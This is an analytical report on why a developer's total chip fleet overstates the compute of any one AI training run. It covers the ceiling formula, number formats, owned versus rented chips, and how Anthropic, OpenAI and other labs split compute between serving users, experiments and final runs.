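# How far total fleet capacity overstates the compute of any single training run

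## Turning a count of chips into a ceiling on one training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is now a common measure of a model's size because it rises roughly with capability and is easy to calculate. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company that rents out computers can confirm how much computing a customer did without revealing the customer's methods. Some laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

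Developers usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Their public statements tend to be brief. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Willison (2025) carries a note of a similar earlier statement, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model.

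Outsiders cannot check such a claim directly, but they can estimate the developer's chip count from electricity use, cloud bills and chip sales. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Working together for three months at ordinary efficiency, that many chips could do about 37 times 10^26 operations. This does not conflict with the claim, because a chip count gives only a ceiling on any one model's training compute. Real runs fall far below that ceiling because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, they cannot all train one model together, and they spend only part of the year on a final run.

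### Chips, operations and training runs

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

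Chips built for this arithmetic are called accelerators. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Most large developers use a mixture, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, is about 0.66 H100e. The size of a developer's fleet is the total H100e of all the chips it owns or rents.

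In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The final training run includes both stages and produces the model that the developer releases. R&D compute is a much larger category that covers all the computing a developer does to build models, including the experiments before the final run.

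### The formula and the reference ceiling

The ceiling is a product of four numbers:

ceiling in FLOP = chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, or model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It never reaches 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the group's database of models, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs spread over many chips.

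For one H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the rated speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Take 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A fleet of 100,000 H100s could therefore put about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP into one run, and a fleet of a million about 3.1 × 10^27. The reference ceiling uses the same settings (90 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit) for every fleet so that fleets of different sizes and years can be compared.

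The assumed run length and utilisation are conventions, so the result is only loosely a ceiling. A run that kept the whole fleet busy for 180 days would exceed it by a factor of two. At 100% utilisation, which nobody attains, the figure would be 2.5 times higher. The reference ceiling is the most compute a fleet could plausibly deliver in a run of ordinary length and efficiency.

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, gives developers the same calculation as a formula, C = N · L · H · U, where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed per chip and U the average utilisation. If a run used several kinds of chip, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changed partway, the developer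 calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one worked example, a small language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, this gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. About 170 H100s running for 90 days would supply that many hours.

The fleet ceiling uses the Commission's formula with different inputs. A developer filling in the form knows how many chips the run used and for how long, but an outsider has to use the entire fleet for N and assume values for L and U, any of which could be wrong.

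### The overstatement factor

The overstatement factor is the fleet ceiling divided by the compute that the run actually used. Because both are products of the same four quantities, the factor splits into four ratios:

overstatement factor = (chips counted ÷ chips used) × (assumed days ÷ actual days) × (assumed utilisation ÷ actual utilisation) × (speed in the assumed number format ÷ speed in the actual format)

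The first ratio already accounts for differences between chip models when chips are counted in H100e. To see how the parts combine, suppose a developer has 400,000 H100s and trains a model on 40,000 of them for 60 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Part | Assumed for the ceiling | Actual run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| Days | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 1.14 |
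| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 1 |
| All together | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 17 |

The four parts can vary by very different amounts. If real utilisation is between 30% and 50%, its ratio is between 0.8 and 1.33. Duration can vary more: a 30-day run contributes a factor of 3, and a 180-day run contributes a factor of 0.5, which lowers the total and can hide an error in another part. The chip ratio has no natural upper limit. In the Anthropic comparison, where the gap is at least 37 for any model under 10^26 FLOP, a run of 30 days at 30% utilisation would account for a factor of 4. A further factor of about 9 would have to come from chips the run didn't use, unless the number format was also wrong.

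### Number formats

A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second when it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, though the numbers are less precise. The H100 is therefore rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Both ratings are correct, so it is easy to take the wrong one from a specification sheet. Using the 8-bit rating for a model trained in 16-bit is alone enough to double the ceiling, from 3.1 × 10^21 to 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP per H100.

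The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit can therefore record up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time, and could in principle exceed the 16-bit reference ceiling. The compute of older or poorly documented runs is even less certain. For example, Epoch AI puts the uncertainty at a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical language model whose creators did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits.

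Anthropic's announcement prompted Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), to revise an earlier guess that one generation of Claude Opus models had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. A total below 10^26 FLOP is at most a third of that, but the commenter only halved the hardware estimate, to about 25,000 H100s, because they now supposed that the training was in 16-bit. The reference settings give similar totals, with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit rating and 7.7 × 10^25 for 25,000 at the 16-bit rating. These are one forum user's guesses about a closed model, and the revision also changed assumptions about utilisation and the amount of training data, but an H100's 8-bit rating is twice its 16-bit rating whether or not the guesses are right.

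The number format used to convert a fleet to H100e can also affect the ceiling. If every chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, the conversion gives the same result in either format. Vladimir_Nesov puts the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4. If so, a fleet of Rubins counted in 8-bit H100e has less than half the 16-bit capacity that the count implies, and the reference ceiling for a 16-bit run on it would be 2.2 times too high. Fleets made up mostly of H100s need no correction, but the correction will grow as newer chips come in.

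### Chip share and annual compute share

People often confuse two percentages that describe how much of a fleet a run takes up. The chip share is the percentage of the fleet's chips that the run occupies while it lasts. The annual compute share is the percentage of a year's chip-hours, or of a year's spending on compute, that the run consumes.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model on 40,000 of them for 90 days. The chip share is 40%. Ninety days is about a quarter of a year, so the annual compute share is 0.40 × 90/365, or about 10%. Both describe the same run, and either leads to its compute when paired with the right total:

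- 40% of the 90-day reference ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^26.
- 10% of the fleet's capacity over a full year at the same utilisation, which is 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, is also 1.2 × 10^26.

Applying a share of annual compute to a 90-day ceiling underestimates the run. If a final run took 10% of a developer's compute for the year, taking 10% of the 90-day ceiling gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the correct figure. The annual share already accounts for the run's short duration, and multiplying it by 90/365, or by a ceiling that covers only 90 days, applies the same reduction again.

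An outsider working from company accounts gets an annual share, because accounts add up a year's spending, while one working from a technical report that gives the number of chips used for a model gets a chip share. When a fleet is growing fast, the annual share should be based on average capacity over the year rather than year-end capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If growth was steadily exponential between those points, the average over the year was about 0.9 million, so multiplying the year-end count by 365 days would give roughly twice the chip-hours that OpenAI actually had.

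### What counts as the run's compute

The denominator of the overstatement factor, the compute of a single training run, also needs a definition. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard method for measuring a model's training compute, and they recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model, usually added around 1%, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Their advice has become less reliable as post-training has grown. An essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI put pretraining at 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, but reported that the compute used for reasoning training, a form of post-training, had since grown about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training could soon make up most of a leading model's training compute, so counting only pretraining would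 miss most of the run.

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model belongs to the most heavily regulated class, those with "systemic risk", the Commission uses a cumulative amount, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which all update the parameters. It also covers generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, if the data is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to produce all 100.

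A good deal stays outside:

- safety testing and other evaluations that do not improve the model
- exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned from it
- failed experiments in making synthetic data, if the developer discards the results
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "teacher" model from which the new one learns by imitation, a technique called distillation
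- repeated calculations that a chip performs only to save memory

The guidelines do not specify whether the compute for an abandoned pretraining run counts. The list implies that it would not, because the run informed the staff without training the released model. If the developer then started the released model from the abandoned run's parameters, a separate rule on reused parameters would count that compute.

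The excluded work still occupies chips, so a strict definition of the run makes the overstatement factor larger even if use of the fleet hasn't changed. This probably matters most for distillation. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, and the Commission's rules leave the training of a teacher model like Behemoth out of the student's total.

Epoch AI's rules are similar to the Commission's but not identical. Its database includes the training of any pretrained model that serves as a component and records fine-tuning in a separate column. In the essay with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes its estimates as the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relies heavily on synthetic text, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. For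 DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. Gaps of that size matter for a legal test, but they matter much less beside an overstatement factor of 17 or 37. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes post-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification from the company.

Both bodies also accept a second method, which needs no chip count. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method where the details are available, since it avoids guessing at utilisation.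 For most closed models these details are unavailable, so the estimate has to be based on hardware.

Estimates of a training run's compute are less precise when made without the developer's logs. The Commission asks developers, who have the logs, for an estimate accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI, working from outside, sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration, is in the least precise grade. If fleet capacity is 17 times a middle-grade estimate, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 170.

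## Chips owned, chips rented and chips actually running

The chip count in the formula should be the number of chips a developer could use for a training run. Outsiders can most easily find how many chips a company owns, because chip makers report their sales to investors and the big buyers report their capital spending. That number can be higher or lower than the number the developer could use. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the many chips they use.

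Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a tracker of who holds the world's AI chips, counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out. On that basis, Google has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together hold over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI's fleet would come out near zero, so the number of chips a company owns can't serve as a ceiling on its training runs if it rents. xAI now owns most of its chips, but it trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle's cloud, which a count of xAI's own hardware would have left out.

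OpenAI rents compute as a matter of policy. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes "partnering rather than owning" as a way to keep the balance sheet light. Sometimes the owner is neither a developer nor a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction and trains no models, borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Ownership may become a better guide to Anthropic's compute later, since Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

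### The five fleets

A more useful count covers the chips a developer can use, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives this count for five American developers at the end of 2025, and Epoch's documentation adds estimates for the end of 2024. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5× |
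| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 3.0× |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are Google's and Meta's AI labs. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought. The SpaceXAI figure depends on how much of a new data centre was live on 31 December, and Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the largest fleet. The estimates for OpenAI go back furthest, to about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and imply that its fleet grew roughly 17-fold over two years.

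At the reference settings, the ceilings for these fleets range from 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP for SpaceXAI to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI. The counts cover available chips, both for serving users and for R&D, and some may have sat idle at times.

They are also nearly a year old, a long time at these growth rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

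### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it reported that capacity as electrical power. Friar gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power added each year. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, Epoch assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time. It then divides the added power by the power each kind of chip needs, including the chip's share of the power for servers and networking.

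An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this accounting, so a megawatt powers about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies about 1,210 H100e. That difference is why OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled.

OpenAI seems to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, which could put the 2023 figure off by a quarter but hardly matters for 2025. A larger uncertainty is whether the company meant the power drawn by the computing equipment or by the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks it probably meant the equipment, but allows a 10% chance that it meant the facility, in which case the equipment's power would be lower than the reported figure by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. With all sources of error combined, the interval for the end of 2025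 extends a little over a quarter either side of 1.74 million.

Dividing a developer's annual rate of spending on cloud computing by the cost of renting one H100e for a year also gives an estimate of its fleet size. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, based on spending of $3.58 billion a year and a rental price of $1.95 an hour for 8,760 hours. For OpenAI, reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 leads to an estimate of 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate based on power.

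The two estimates probably agree more closely than the precision of the methods justifies. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method, and its interval for 2025 runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million. Still, the two methods share few inputs, and both make a fleet half or twice as large as the central estimate unlikely. An error of a quarter or a third is small compared with an overstatement factor of 17.

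The figure for Anthropic has a weaker basis. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that a competitor's estimate may be biased and allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The estimate also doesn't fit reported spending especially well. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo's estimate would put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs.

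Anthropic's fleet is unlikely to be much smaller than 842,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs.

### Chips sold but not yet running

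Google and Meta have not disclosed their labs' power, so the estimates for them have to start from chip purchases. But a purchased chip may not be running yet. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the chip, and the first recipient may be a firm that assembles servers, so the chip can then spend weeks or months in storage, in transit or in a half-finished data centre.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

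A delay of a few months removes so much capacity because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and every chip waits *L* years before it starts running, the share in operation is *g* to the power of −*L*. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a three-month delay leaves 76% of chips running and a six-month delay leaves 58%, close to the 80% and 60% in Epoch AI's figures. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, a three-month delay would leave 96% running.

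There is little evidence on the delay between chips being delivered and being used. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported about three months between delivery and first income, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. New designs can take longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers.

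Using one typical delay for every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running immediately. If 20 million H100e had been sold and the stock tripled annually, about 11 million would be running. Applying the one-year delay to every chip would give an estimate of fewer than 7 million.

This has little effect on the OpenAI estimate, which starts from the power of data centres already in use. The delay matters there only for guessing which generation of chips used that power.

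### What Google and Meta do with the rest

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running and attributes 46% of those to DeepMind, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. Google's owned fleet is about 3.1 times the size of DeepMind's. Installation delay accounts for a factor of about 1.45, and Google's other uses account for a factor of about 2.2.

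The 46% comes from one disclosure and two guesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Part of the cloud half still counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud is also how businesses pay to use the Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind-related work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

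The remainder went to outside cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to Google's own advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving cars. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone use about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because if half went to the cloud business and 40% to research, only a tenth would be left for every consumer use of Gemini and all of Google's other AI. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind is therefore wide, and for a fleet of 5 million chips, the ratio of owned to used chips could be anywhere from 2 to 5.

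Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, 2.3 times what its lab used. About 1.72 million were running, and Epoch AI estimates that the lab used roughly half of those, plus some 90,000 that Meta rented. Most of the other running chips were used for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These models are also large, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to keep assigning chips to them. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommendations, rather than to generative AI.

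Meta has not disclosed how it splits its chips. Some analysts on a mid-2025 podcast estimated that recommendation systems use 50–60% of its GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Over the range chosen by Epoch AI, which calls its choice "vibe-sy", the ratio of owned to used chips at Meta runs from 1.4 to 3.8.

Meta is also becoming a large renter. In 2025 it signed cloud contracts worth roughly $7–8 billion a year, few of which had started by December. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, that would rent about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Once the contracts are fully under way, a count of the chips Meta owns will leave out rented capacity equal to more than half of what its lab had at the end of 2025.

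A strict ceiling also depends on which chips a parent company could move to its lab. Google could in principle take chips from its own products for a few months to train a Gemini model, but it can't easily take back those it has promised to customers. On Epoch AI's figures, cloud work unrelated to DeepMind occupied about 1.1 million of Google's 3.42 million running H100e. Without touching that work, Google could have used at most the other 2.3 million to train one model, slightly under half of what it owned.

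### Chips that change hands

Renting can move chips from one developer's fleet to another's without changing who owns them. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e, and the operating part of Colossus 2 held about the same amount. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. According to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had run into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. SpaceX was also training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026).

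Colossus 1 alone could supply about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the reference settings. The rental deal moved that amount from SpaceXAI's ceiling to Anthropic's, but a table of chip ownership would not change. Adding SpaceX's owned chips to Anthropic's rented ones would count the whole site twice.

The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic meant to use the rented capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers. That capacity still counts as part of Anthropic's fleet, because chips that take over serving subscribers can free others for training.

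The arrangement has kept changing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX described about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once the last of the capacity arrived in December. The higher rent points to a larger fleet, but we can't work out the number of chips without knowing their type and price. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose this part of its fleet in about the time one reference run takes.

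Google, the largest owner, also rents chips. From October 2026 it was due to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month. SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Epoch AI estimated SpaceX's fleet at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI before the Google rental began.

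### Models on a cloud partner's chips

Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models and run them on their own hardware, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and now receives none. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes these chips, which could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. Under either arrangement, OpenAI can't order Microsoft to stop serving customers and train a model instead, so these chips shouldn't count toward the most compute OpenAI could use for a training run.

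When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing, records all the revenue and gives the cloud company a share. Anthropic's reported spending therefore probably includes the chips used to serve those sales. Epoch AI does not try to remove them from its estimate, even though Anthropic may be unable to reassign them to research.

Epoch AI estimates from revenue shares that the chips cloud partners use to serve Claude made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Cloud partners received $360 million that year. If this was 20–40% of what customers paid for Claude through them, those customers paid between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion; using $1.8 billion would nearly double the 10% estimate. Its May article had treated these chips as an addition of roughly 25% to Anthropic's fleet. With the newer figure, excluding them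 lowers Anthropic's reference ceiling from about 3.7 × 10^27 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

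## How developers divide their chips between users, experiments and final runs

Even a developer that controls its whole fleet can't use every chip for one training run without taking its products offline, because some chips have to answer customers' requests. Final training runs use only a small part of the chips left for research. Developers seldom publish how they divide their chips, so most of the evidence comes from how they divide their spending.

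### Chips that serve users

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $3 billion on training compute. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but that was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the 2024 research cost about $2 billion and total R&D compute about $5 billion. Inference was then 26% of the $6.8 billion total. Assuming three years instead would raise the research cost to $3 billion and lower the inference share only to 23%.

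The documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. They fit what else is known about OpenAI's finances that year. The company had about $3.7 billion in revenue, so spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50%, which Epoch AI considers plausible.

In 2025 OpenAI split its spending about evenly between R&D and inference, which means about $8 billion each on a reported total of $16.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue for the year as $13.07 billion, from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Spending $8 billion on inference would leave a margin of a little under 40% on that revenue.

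Anthropic reportedly had a 40% margin in the same year. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that leaves $2.7 billion in costs, which Epoch AI used as its estimate of the company's inference spending. The estimate is probably a little high because it counts everything Anthropic spent on earning its revenue as inference. Anthropic also spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to be all of its R&D compute.

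Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. They spend much less on inference relative to R&D.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
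| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third of $8.9 billion | under 33% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The row for Anthropic in 2026 comes from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total as $8.945 billion for the six months to 30 June, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the money went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving Claude's customers.

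Serving customers therefore cost Anthropic less than $3 billion, or under 19 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 60 cents in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to the figures covering different costs, since the 2025 figure covers every cost of earning revenue and the 2026 total includes infrastructure as well as chips. But the fall is large, and it means a developer's revenue can grow much faster than the number of chips it needs to serve its users.

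These inference figures exclude the work that models do for a developer's own staff. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code, the chips are running inference, but a company would normally record the cost as R&D.

The chips that serve users are too few to explain an overstatement factor of 17 or 37. At an inference share of 26%, the ceiling for the whole fleet is 1.4 times the ceiling for the R&D chips alone. At 50% it is twice as high, and at Z.ai's 5% the two are nearly the same. Much of the overstatement comes from how developers divide their R&D compute.

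### How Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs

No developer in the table reports what its final training runs cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of training each company's released models from the size of each model's run, then compared the total with the R&D compute bill in the company's accounts.

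Denain and Wu first matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in calendar 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

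They then took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database. When a company had released both a base model and a refined version of it, they counted the base model's compute only once. They used a 90% interval for models with too little published information for a precise figure.

To turn FLOP into dollars, they worked out how many chip-hours a run needed and multiplied by the price of an hour:

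cost = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that the Chinese companies trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They therefore assumed a utilisation of only 15–35% for pretraining, below Epoch AI's usual range. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

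For example, pretraining a model might take 10^24 FLOP. An H800 at 25% utilisation does 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would cost $1.2 million with the most favourable utilisation and price, and $5.6 million with the least favourable.

Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty with a simulation that calculated the total 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation and a price at random from distributions centred within the assumed ranges. Each draw applied the same price and utilisation to all of a company's models, since both depend largely on the market and hardware of the time. This widens the final interval, because an error in the price affects every model in the same direction and can't average out.

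Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is older and covers models that OpenAI released or announced between about the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For most of them, Epoch AI used the same conversion from FLOP to dollars, but for GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price.

### Final runs as a share of R&D

At all three companies, final runs took less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget.

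| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Approximate 90% range of the share | 4–22% | 11–46% | 6–25% |

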